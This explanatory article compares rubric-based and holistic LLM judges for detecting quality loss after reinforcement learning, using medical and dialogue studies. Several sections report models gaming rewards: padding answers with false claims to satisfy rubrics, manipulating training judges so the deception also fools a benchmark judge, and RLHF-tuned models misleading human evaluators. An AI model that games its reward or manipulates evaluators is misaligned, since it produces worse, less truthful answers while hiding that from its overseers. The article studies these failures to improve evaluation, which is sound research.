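# Rubric-based and holistic evaluation of RL-tuned language models: which one detects a loss of quality

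## How a tuned model is compared with its base, with and without a rubric

During the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score answers in mathematics and code. No such program exists for medical questions or requests for advice, so developers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks the answer against these criteria. To find out whether the training improved the model, developers can apply a rubric again, or they can ask a judge whether the tuned model's answer or the base model's is better as a whole. The question is which of these methods detects a loss of quality.

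Published findings are mixed on which method detects a loss of quality. In the Scale AI paper *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics. Three strong judges preferred the trained model on most prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred its base when they had no rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine but the opposite in dialogue, where two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model, while its scores on a separate set of appropriateness criteria fell.

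The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, and the tuned model is the same model afterwards. A base model may already have been fine-tuned in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had already learnt to follow instructions, so their comparison covers only the gains and losses from the last stage of training.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

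For each training prompt the model writes a group of answers, 16 in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues and 8 in those of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The training judge, meaning the judge whose verdicts serve as the reward, then reads each answer beside the rubric and returns a yes or a no for every criterion. A formula turns the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud and colleagues use this one:

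$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The weight is positive if the criterion describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable, in which case the answer earns $|w_k|$ points by avoiding it. The score lies between 0 and 1.

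HealthBench, a widely used set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, has a different convention. It subtracts the points for undesirable behaviour and divides by the positive weights alone:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

This score can fall below zero, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* clips it to the range from 0 to 1 when using it as a reward. If $P$ is the sum of the positive weights and $N$ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, then $R = (P\,S + N)/(P+N)$. Before clipping, the two formulas therefore rank any two answers to the same prompt in the same order, but the scores themselves can differ considerably. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one training run on HealthBench both ways, using the same answers and verdicts. The score rose from 0.212 for the base model to 0.308 for the tuned model under the original formula, and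 from 0.474 to 0.539 under the other. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires knowing which denominator each paper used.

The sign of a criterion's weight is also a poor guide to what the criterion checks. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something. "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" is absence-based, yet it can carry a positive weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) phrased all their "pitfall" criteria in that positive form in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early account of this kind of training.

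The last step is the update. Both Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. In the usual form, answer $j$ gets an advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Only the standing within the group counts, so a mediocre answer gets a push if its neighbours score lower still. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the rubric gives no direction at all. That happens in practice: *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a late stage of one run at which all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of the groups, leaving only length penalties and other extra terms to tell them apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, place the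 root of the trouble at this top end of the scale, where a reward cannot reliably separate an excellent answer from a merely great one.

### Judging without the rubric

To compare two models with a rubric, an evaluator scores an answer from each and sees which score is higher. Evaluators without a rubric commonly use one of two procedures.

One way to compare a tuned model with its base is to have judges rate both models' answers to the same question. Mahmoud and colleagues showed each judge the question and both answers, and asked for marks from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, followed by an overall mark that did not have to be the average of the five. Each judge rated every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two sets of marks because a judge may favour an answer for its position on the page.

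The other method is a blind pairwise comparison, in which the judge only picks a winner. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge receives the prompt and two anonymous answers, and considers usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and needless length. It judges each pair twice, once in each order. A win counts only if the two decisions agree, and the win rate leaves out ties and contradictory decisions. In the dialogue comparison, one of the judges left 117 of 300 pairs without a winner, so its win rate covers only the remaining 183.

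A "rubric-free" judge lacks criteria for the particular prompt, but it may well have a list of general qualities to consider. Both judges here have such a list, and the two lists above differ. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judges to count false claims. The instructions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, as the paper describes them, name verbosity but not factual accuracy.

### An invented example

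In an invented example, a user writes, "I twisted my ankle this morning and it is swollen. What should I do?" The base model replies in three sentences. The tuned model writes a page, which includes the claim that if you can still move your toes, nothing is broken. This is false and could lead someone with a fracture to stay home.

| Criterion | Weight | Base answer | Tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
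| Advises keeping weight off the ankle | +5 | yes | yes |
| Suggests ice wrapped in a cloth | +3 | no | yes |
| Suggests a bandage and raising the foot | +3 | no | yes |
| Names a sign that calls for an X-ray | +5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends running on the ankle today | −4 | no | no |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 20. The base answer gets 5 + 5 points for what it includes and 4 for what it avoids, so it scores 14/20, or 0.70. The tuned answer scores 20/20, or 1.00. Under the HealthBench formula, the scores are 10/16 and 16/16. An empty answer would score 0.20 under the first formula, because it would get the 4 points for not advising anyone to go running.

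All ten of the judge's verdicts are correct, and a more capable judge would return the same ones. If the model had sampled both answers in training, as a group of two, the mean score would have been 0.85, the standard deviation 0.15 and the advantages −1 and +1, so the update would have pushed the model towards the answer with the false claim.

Adding a criterion for the failure helps only if the penalty is large enough. With a sixth criterion, "says that movable toes rule out a fracture", at −4, the tuned answer still wins by 20/24 to 18/24. The penalty must exceed the 6 points that the two extra tips are worth to reverse the ranking. At −10, the base answer leads by 24/30 to 20/30.

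A judge without a rubric might spot the false claim and mark the tuned answer down, or miss it and reward the fuller reply, and the procedure doesn't determine which will happen.

Existing rubrics can miss errors, and adding criteria helps only if they bear on the error in question. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests whether medical rubrics can tell original answers from answers that contain hallucinations (false statements made up by a model). On HealthBench and another medical benchmark, the two kinds of answer tied less often when a question had more criteria. But on HealthBench, the improvement in telling them apart levelled off as the number of criteria grew.

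Mahmoud and colleagues would call it reward hacking if training steadily moved a model towards answers like the long one about the ankle, because the optimised score would go up while the model moved away from the quality that the score was meant to measure. The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they trained models against an imperfect learned reward and saw a "gold" reward, itself a model used in place of human raters, first rise and then fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as catering to the preferences of the training judge, and measures it by the gap between that judge's scores and those of a stronger one. The ankle answer would not count as reward hacking under this definition, because both judges would give it full marks.

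### Four choices that change together

As the example suggests, experiments in this field are hard to compare because an evaluation involves at least four separate choices, and removing the rubric usually changes several of them.

In one part of their work, Mahmoud and colleagues isolate the effect of the choice of judge. They give the same prompts, answers, rubrics and formula to the training judge and to a reference panel of three stronger models from different developers, used only for evaluation, so any gap in the scores comes from the judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum, $J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$, of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases (such as favoring long or flattering answers) and random noise. A stronger judge has its own $B$, and *Rubric Dropout* says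 its stronger judge is "not ground truth". The paper looks at whether the gap between the two judges widens during training, because a constant bias would move a whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

In its medical comparison, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps one judge and changes the criteria. It scores the same models first on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria and then on a set that represents a consensus among physicians.

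The formulas above combine the verdicts by additive aggregation, a weighted sum in which one criterion can make up for another, as the ice and the bandage made up for the false claim. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a judge that reads the entire rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This judge is holistic in how it arrives at a number but not in what it looks at, so the word "holistic" is ambiguous on its own.

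Finally, the comparison may use the same kind of rubric that supplied the training reward. A higher score then shows that the optimisation worked, but a model can achieve that while its answers get worse. Training gives the model no direct incentive to satisfy held-out criteria superficially, because they were never part of the reward.

In their main comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues use the same three judge models for rubric-based and rubric-free evaluation. Without the rubric, the judges look at different things, weigh them as they see fit, and apply a standard that was never the reward. The disagreement between the two evaluations is real, but this comparison alone can't show which of these three differences caused it.

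### What a disagreement would have to look like

For any prompt on which both kinds of judge pick a winner, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Rubric-free judge prefers base | Rubric-free judge prefers tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Rubric-based judge prefers base** | Both record a loss | Only the rubric-based judge records a loss |
| **Rubric-based judge prefers tuned** | Only the rubric-free judge records a loss | Neither records a loss |

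A rubric detects losses that an overall judge misses if a fair number of prompts fall in the upper right cell and the losses there are real. The lower left cell holds the opposite case, where the overall judgment indicates a loss and the rubric does not. Mahmoud and colleagues found most of their medical prompts in this cell.

The condition about real losses matters because the table records only preferences. In the upper right cell, the rubric may have penalised an answer for missing an emergency, or penalised a good answer for leaving out a detail nobody needed. Telling these apart requires a third source of evidence, such as a fact check or a physician's opinion. A prompt in the lower right cell may also hide a loss of quality, since a false claim will end up there if no criterion covers it and the rubric-free judge overlooks it.

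The model's row also depends on which rubric the evaluator picks. In the medical experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge recorded a gain for the tuned model on the prompt-specific criteria, which places it in the bottom row, and a loss on the physicians' consensus criteria, which places it in the top row.

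## The case that rubrics detect losses that holistic judges miss

Supporters of rubrics argue that length, a confident tone and neat formatting can sway a holistic judge. A model trained on that judge's verdicts learns to write long, confident, neatly formatted answers, and a similar judge will later score it higher whether or not the content has improved. If a rubric has a criterion for the user's word limit, a reply that is too long fails that criterion however well it reads. An evaluator can also compare each criterion's pass rate before and after training to find which requirements the tuned model now fails more often.

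Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, argue that a judge without a checklist must also decide which aspects to consider, while a checklist turns grading into "a series of specific yes/no questions", some of which a program can answer. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), argues that "rubric decomposition makes quality verification tractable" where no program can check the answer. Both make this case mainly for training rewards. Whether rubrics are also better at detecting a loss of quality after training is a separate question, and much of the evidence addresses only one of these two uses.

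### Length and style

The best-known weakness of overall judgement is a preference for length. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this verbosity bias, the tendency to favour a longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, padded them with repetition, and asked several language models whether the new version was better. All the judges appeared susceptible, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, told models to argue in 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the debaters' ratings rose with the word count, at the expense of shorter and more truthful arguments.

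Training can exploit the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which a model trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes ended up writing long answers of lower quality.

Evaluators responded by correcting for length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and its developers introduced a corrected win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In outline,

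$$\Pr(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta\, f(\Delta L) + \gamma_x\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha$ stands for the model's quality, $\gamma_x$ for the instruction, and $f(\Delta L)$ for the effect of the length difference, which is zero when the answers are equally long. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected rate. *RainbowPO* puts the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, at 0.98 after the correction and 0.93 before it.

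Later work found that the bias depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was truncated, every judge picked the longer one in at least 88% of cases, so the judges could often tell useful length from padding. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that judges that also process images share the problem and are even more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers.

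A preference for length does not show that holistic judges in general miss losses, because an evaluator can pick a judge without the preference or correct for it. A preference for a certain tone is harder to correct for because tone can't be counted the way words can. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident answers, even wrong ones, among the known biases of language-model judges, and recommends rubric-based scoring to counter it. The recommendation appears in a summary of biases and remedies, so it is weak evidence that rubric-based scoring reduces the bias.

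### Human verdicts after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates human approval, can make errors harder for people to spot. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the second, a model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them.

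Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but people approved of the answers more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
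| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares equally incorrect answers. The tuned models gave more consistent arguments for wrong choices and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later challenged this experiment. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that roughly 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy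 rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two set-ups. The original researchers replied that limiting the information was part of a realistic design, although their paper doesn't mention this choice.

The challenge casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such misleading models. It matters less for detection, because people accepted many more wrong answers from the tuned models, whatever made those models persuasive.

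The experiment makes only half of the case for rubrics. The evaluators gave one verdict on correctness, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would hold up better. Their programming task even points to a weakness of short checklists. The model was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that pass simple tests, including the few that the evaluators wrote. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the base model's program passed 58.3% of them. The benchmark's longer list of tests, which was not used in training, detected a loss that the evaluator's tests missed.

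### A model that deceived several overall judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., March 2026) reports a controlled test of how models respond to training with different holistic judges. As in the earlier work by Gao and colleagues, a strong model served as the ground truth. This "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its marks. Some of these smaller judges gave a mark immediately, while others had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and reasoned before marking. Each then supplied the reward for tuning small language models, and the gold-standard judge marked the tuned models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

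The models tuned with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking. Most of them eventually got full marks from the training judge, while their marks from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The models tuned with reasoning judges got high marks from both, and their gold-standard marks climbed steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

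The researchers read 100 answers from a tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to get those high marks by manipulating the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The manipulation also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares whole answers. The model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against the baseline there, ahead of much stronger systems such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A version trained with pairwise comparisons did equally well on creative writing and scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

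This is strong evidence that a second overall judge is not a sufficient safeguard. Arena-Hard-V2 used a different judge, different prompts and a different form of comparison, but the deception still succeeded. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against the pattern didn't help either, and people discovered the loss by reading the answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried rubrics, but the models tuned with a rubric-guided judge still hacked the reward, which counts against rubrics. The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a non-reasoning judge received it both during its training and when it supplied rewards. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the rubric raised this judge's agreement with the gold standard from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 afterward.

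A supporter of rubrics can answer that this judge still gave a single overall mark, so the experiment didn't test separate verdicts on each criterion. No one applied a rubric to the manipulative answers from the other runs, either. A question such as "Does the text contain the essay the user asked for?" looks harder to evade than a request for an overall mark, but text that can manipulate a judge into giving a high mark might also get a false "yes". The study offers no evidence either way.

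### What educational research adds

In education, an analytic rubric has a separate scale for each quality, such as reasoning or grammar, while a holistic rubric gives one mark for the whole piece. According to a guide by the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (2020), which draws partly on a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individuals and identifying what they need to learn. Holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for assessing large populations. By analogy, an analytic rubric would suit a developer who wants to know what a model has become worse at, while a holistic one might be enough to show whether it has become worse on average.

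*Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) cites a review by Jonsson and Svingby, which found that teachers mark more reliably with a rubric. The review also found that markers agree more closely with their own earlier marks than with each other's. Reliability here means consistency, which doesn't guarantee that the marks are correct.

Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment shows how that can happen. They wrote two essays on globalisation. One was polished but didn't properly answer the question, and the other answered it fully but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Students marked one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with an analytic rubric that gave only 10 points to writing mechanics.

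| Markers | Essay | Mean mark without rubric | Mean mark with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Polished, poor answer | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Education students | Full answer, many errors | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Business students | Polished, poor answer | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Business students | Full answer, many errors | 73.1 | 59.2 |

When the education students used the rubric, the polished essay's lead grew from 6.8 points to 9.5. The business students preferred the full answer by 5.3 points without the rubric and by 0.8 with it. Different students marked each essay, so small differences may be chance, but there is no sign in these figures that the rubric turned the markers' attention from style to content. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that rubrics may not improve marking unless the markers are well trained in using them.

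### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

The evidence for rubrics is stronger when they supply the training reward. Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B, all with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest version, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 on a Likert scale, without any criteria. In others, it had a rubric for each prompt, which a language model had written after seeing a reference answer. The best rubric version beat the Likert version by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and, after training on science prompts, by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

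In that best version, the judge read the rubric but gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up separate verdicts. The result therefore supports giving a judge explicit criteria more than it supports the scoring formula.

A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, with training prompts from HealthBench, helps separate the value of a list of criteria from the value of the information in it. Training with a plain Likert reward led to a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer, without a rubric, raised this to 31.7%. A rubric written without a reference answer led to 32.0%, and one written from a reference answer led to 35.9%. The reference answer alone was therefore enough for about two thirds of the total gain. The list also had value of its own, since rubrics that a small model, Qwen-7B-Instruct, wrote without reference answers still led to 31.9%.

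Viswanathan and colleagues generated a checklist for each of 130,000 general user instructions by having a language model look at answers of varying quality and list the ways in which they could fail. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then scored pairs of answers on each item from 0 to 100, and programs checked items such as required keywords. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the better answer of each pair as a positive example and the worse one as a negative example. This method trains on a fixed set of pairs, unlike the GRPO training in the other experiments.

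For comparison, they also chose the better answers with Skywork, a leading reward model that gives each answer a single score, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers win an overall comparison, while the other benchmarks check separate requirements.

| Evaluation | Before tuning | Skywork | Judge without checklist | Checklists |
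|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |

The Skywork column comes close to what supporters of rubrics predict. The tuned model won more overall comparisons but met fewer requirements on FollowBench and under strict scoring on IFEval. Controlling for length cuts the gain on AlpacaEval from 11.3 points to 5.3. FollowBench also shows which kinds of constraints the model got worse at, which a single win rate can't show. The share of prompts on which the model met every constraint fell from 60.0% to 52.8% for content constraints and from 78.1% to 74.7% for situation constraints,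 while it rose slightly for format and style.

The pattern has exceptions. The Skywork-tuned model improved on InFoBench, which also checks separate requirements, and its loss on IFEval disappears under loose scoring, which tidies answers slightly before checking them. When the judge without a checklist chose the training examples, AlpacaEval showed a loss, as the itemised benchmarks did. The overall and itemised benchmarks also use different prompts, so an overall judge might have detected the neglected constraints if it had compared the FollowBench answers. A stricter test would apply both methods to the same answers, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did for dialogue.

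In early runs, models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To fix this, Viswanathan and colleagues added a general requirement to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone. This requirement is close to the general quality that a rubric-free judge considers.

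### Whether a better reward is a better detector

The 31% gain on HealthBench is problematic evidence because HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation. A model that had only learned to satisfy rubrics, or this judge, could show the same gain.

Supporters have a good reply to the charge of circularity, because the rubric-trained model also improved on GPQA-Diamond, which is scored against correct answers rather than rubrics. The checklist-trained model in the table also did better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where the judges had no checklist. These results indicate that criteria can be a useful reward, but they do not establish that criteria detect regressions better than holistic judges do. A signal can be good for training and still be a poor way to identify the better of two answers.

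Viswanathan and colleagues found just that. On RewardBench, which tests how often a scoring method picks the better of two answers, Skywork was more accurate than checklists in every category for which they give both figures:

| RewardBench category | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | 89.9% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 93.0% | 71.4% |
| Reasoning | 98.1% | 88.5% |

Yet Skywork was the less reliable reward in most of their training comparisons. The gap is widest in safety, perhaps because a checklist that a model derives from a harmful instruction gives credit for following it. Liu and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between judging and training. Their 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 89.3), but the two had very different effects on the models trained with them.

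The best reply is a detection test that involves no training. Gunjal and colleagues took clinician-approved answers to 3,027 HealthBench prompts and had a language model make each one worse, for instance by removing a warning or adding a subtle medical error. People screened the altered answers to confirm that they were worse. Judges of several sizes then marked both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Every judge gave the better answer the higher mark more often with the rubric than without it, and the smallest judges improved the most.

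This supports the central claim directly, because the losses were real and known in advance. However, the comparison somewhat favoured rubrics. The most helpful rubrics drew on reference answers, and if those were also the approved answers in the test, the rubrics partly described the answers the judge was supposed to choose. Rubrics written without a reference helped less, but still did better than marking without a rubric. The judges without rubrics also had to mark each answer on its own, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that language models are better at comparing two answers than at rating one.

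The two tests of detection are easier to reconcile given the information each method had. On RewardBench, the checklists came without reference or sample answers and competed with reward models built specifically to predict preferences. In the medical test, the same judge worked with and without criteria, and the best criteria contained expert knowledge that a small judge may lack. Rubrics seem to help most when they include checks the judge would not make on its own.

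The degraded medical answers also differ from those of a model trained on rubrics. The edits removed warnings and details and reduced accuracy without regard to any rubric, so many of the losses probably fell on points that the rubric covered. Reinforcement learning against a rubric rewards the model only for keeping those points, so it can get worse at everything else.

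## The case that holistic judges detect losses that rubrics miss

The reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found on medical prompts is the most direct evidence that a rubric can miss this kind of loss.

### The training runs

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for one run and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the other. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge, agreeing with the reference panel on 82.9% of criteria for medical prompts, compared with 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. The runs otherwise used the same settings. Each medical run went through 12,519 prompts five times, and each science run went through 19,806 prompts five times.

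The main comparison uses the medical run trained with the stronger judge. A weak training judge gives credit for criteria that the answers don't meet, and a model can learn to exploit that. With the stronger judge, such exploitation is a less likely explanation if the answers are worse.

The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 prompts generated with language models. Several models each read a prompt, a reference answer and some general principles, and propose criteria. A further step merges their proposals and removes duplicates. A model then examines two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer "exceptional" rather than "excellent". Medical prompts have more than 30 criteria on average. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every criterion has a positive weight, so a rubric can discourage a fault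 only by giving points for its absence.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the tuned model with the base model on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without them. Each judge also preferred the base model individually when it had no rubric, GPT-5.4 on 73.0% of prompts, Gemini on 72.4% and Claude on 68.0%.

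To compare the two evaluations prompt by prompt, the researchers excluded every prompt on which either one ended in a tie. With results decided by a majority vote of the three judges, 432 of the 500 prompts remained. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 718 prompts remained. OpenAI built HealthBench with input from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Introducing HealthBench*.

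| | Medical: rubric-free judges prefer base | Medical: rubric-free judges prefer tuned | HealthBench: rubric-free judges prefer base | HealthBench: rubric-free judges prefer tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rubric-based judges prefer base** | 51 | 8 | 170 | 61 |
| **Rubric-based judges prefer tuned** | 304 | 69 | 237 | 250 |

On the medical prompts, the same model won under both evaluations only 27.8% of the time. In 304 cases (70.4%), the tuned model won under the rubric, but the rubric-free judges preferred the base model. On HealthBench, the two evaluations had the same winner on 58.5% of prompts, and the tuned model won under the rubric but lost with the judges on 33.0%.

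Only the rubric recorded a loss on 8 of the decided medical prompts (1.9%) and 61 of the decided HealthBench prompts (8.5%).

Most of these cases disappear under a stricter rule that counts a prompt only if all three judges agree in both evaluations. Of the 255 medical prompts that remain, only the rubric recorded a loss on 1, and only the holistic evaluation recorded a loss on 195. On HealthBench, 391 prompts remain, and the corresponding counts are 21 and 131.

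The same counts give a rough detection rate. If the rubric-free majority was right every time it preferred the base, the rubric detected 51 of 355 losses on the medical prompts (14%) and 170 of 407 on HealthBench (42%). If the rubric was right every time it preferred the base, the rubric-free judges detected 51 of 59 losses (86%) and 170 of 231 (74%). Neither assumption can be entirely true, and no one checked by other means which losses were real. Still, on both sets of prompts, the rubric-free judges missed a smaller share of the losses recorded by the rubric than the rubric missed of the losses recorded by the judges.

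The medical counts are a somewhat unfair test of rubrics, though. Training raised the model's scores on criteria from the same collection, so it worked against the losses that such a rubric could record. The rubric favoured the base model on only 59 of the 432 prompts, compared with 231 of 718 on HealthBench, whose criteria played no part in training. The small number of losses that only the rubric detected is therefore partly a result of training on similar rubrics.

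A comparison between two judges who both use the rubric, as in *Rubric Dropout*, would not have revealed the reversal.

### What the judges marked down

The rubric-free judges' average marks, out of 7, show where they saw the loss:

| Quality | Medical: base → tuned | Change | HealthBench: base → tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.60 → 5.44 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.78 → 4.36 | −0.42 |
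| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.42 → 4.04 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.82 → 5.56 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.11 → 5.14 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | −1.02 | 4.64 → 4.41 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, all three judges gave the tuned model lower marks for factual correctness, conciseness and relevance, and a lower mark overall. Only completeness improved. The size of the declines varied by judge, with Gemini's mark for factual correctness falling by 1.11 points and Claude's by 0.55.

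The conciseness mark changed by far the most, so the judges may simply have disliked long answers. The average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Without conciseness, the average of the other four marks falls by only about 0.26 points on the medical prompts and rises by about 0.05 on HealthBench. A user who wants a thorough answer and doesn't mind length might therefore see little wrong with the tuned model's replies to the HealthBench prompts.

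That user would still have to accept the lower marks for factual correctness, which matter more in medicine than a few unnecessary paragraphs. An average that weights all four qualities equally lets extra coverage make up for false statements. The case for rubric-free judges is therefore strongest on factual correctness and weakest on conciseness, where people's preferences differ.

In the other three runs, the tuned model also kept winning on completeness, while its win rates for correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety fell below 50%.

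| Prompts | Training judge | Growth in answer length | Change in overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The win rates for the four runs come from GPT-5.4 alone, which is probably why the medical change is −0.95 here but −1.02 for the full panel. A better training judge cut the overall loss by more than half in both subjects but didn't remove it. Even in the mildest case, the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the tuned model won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons with its base model.

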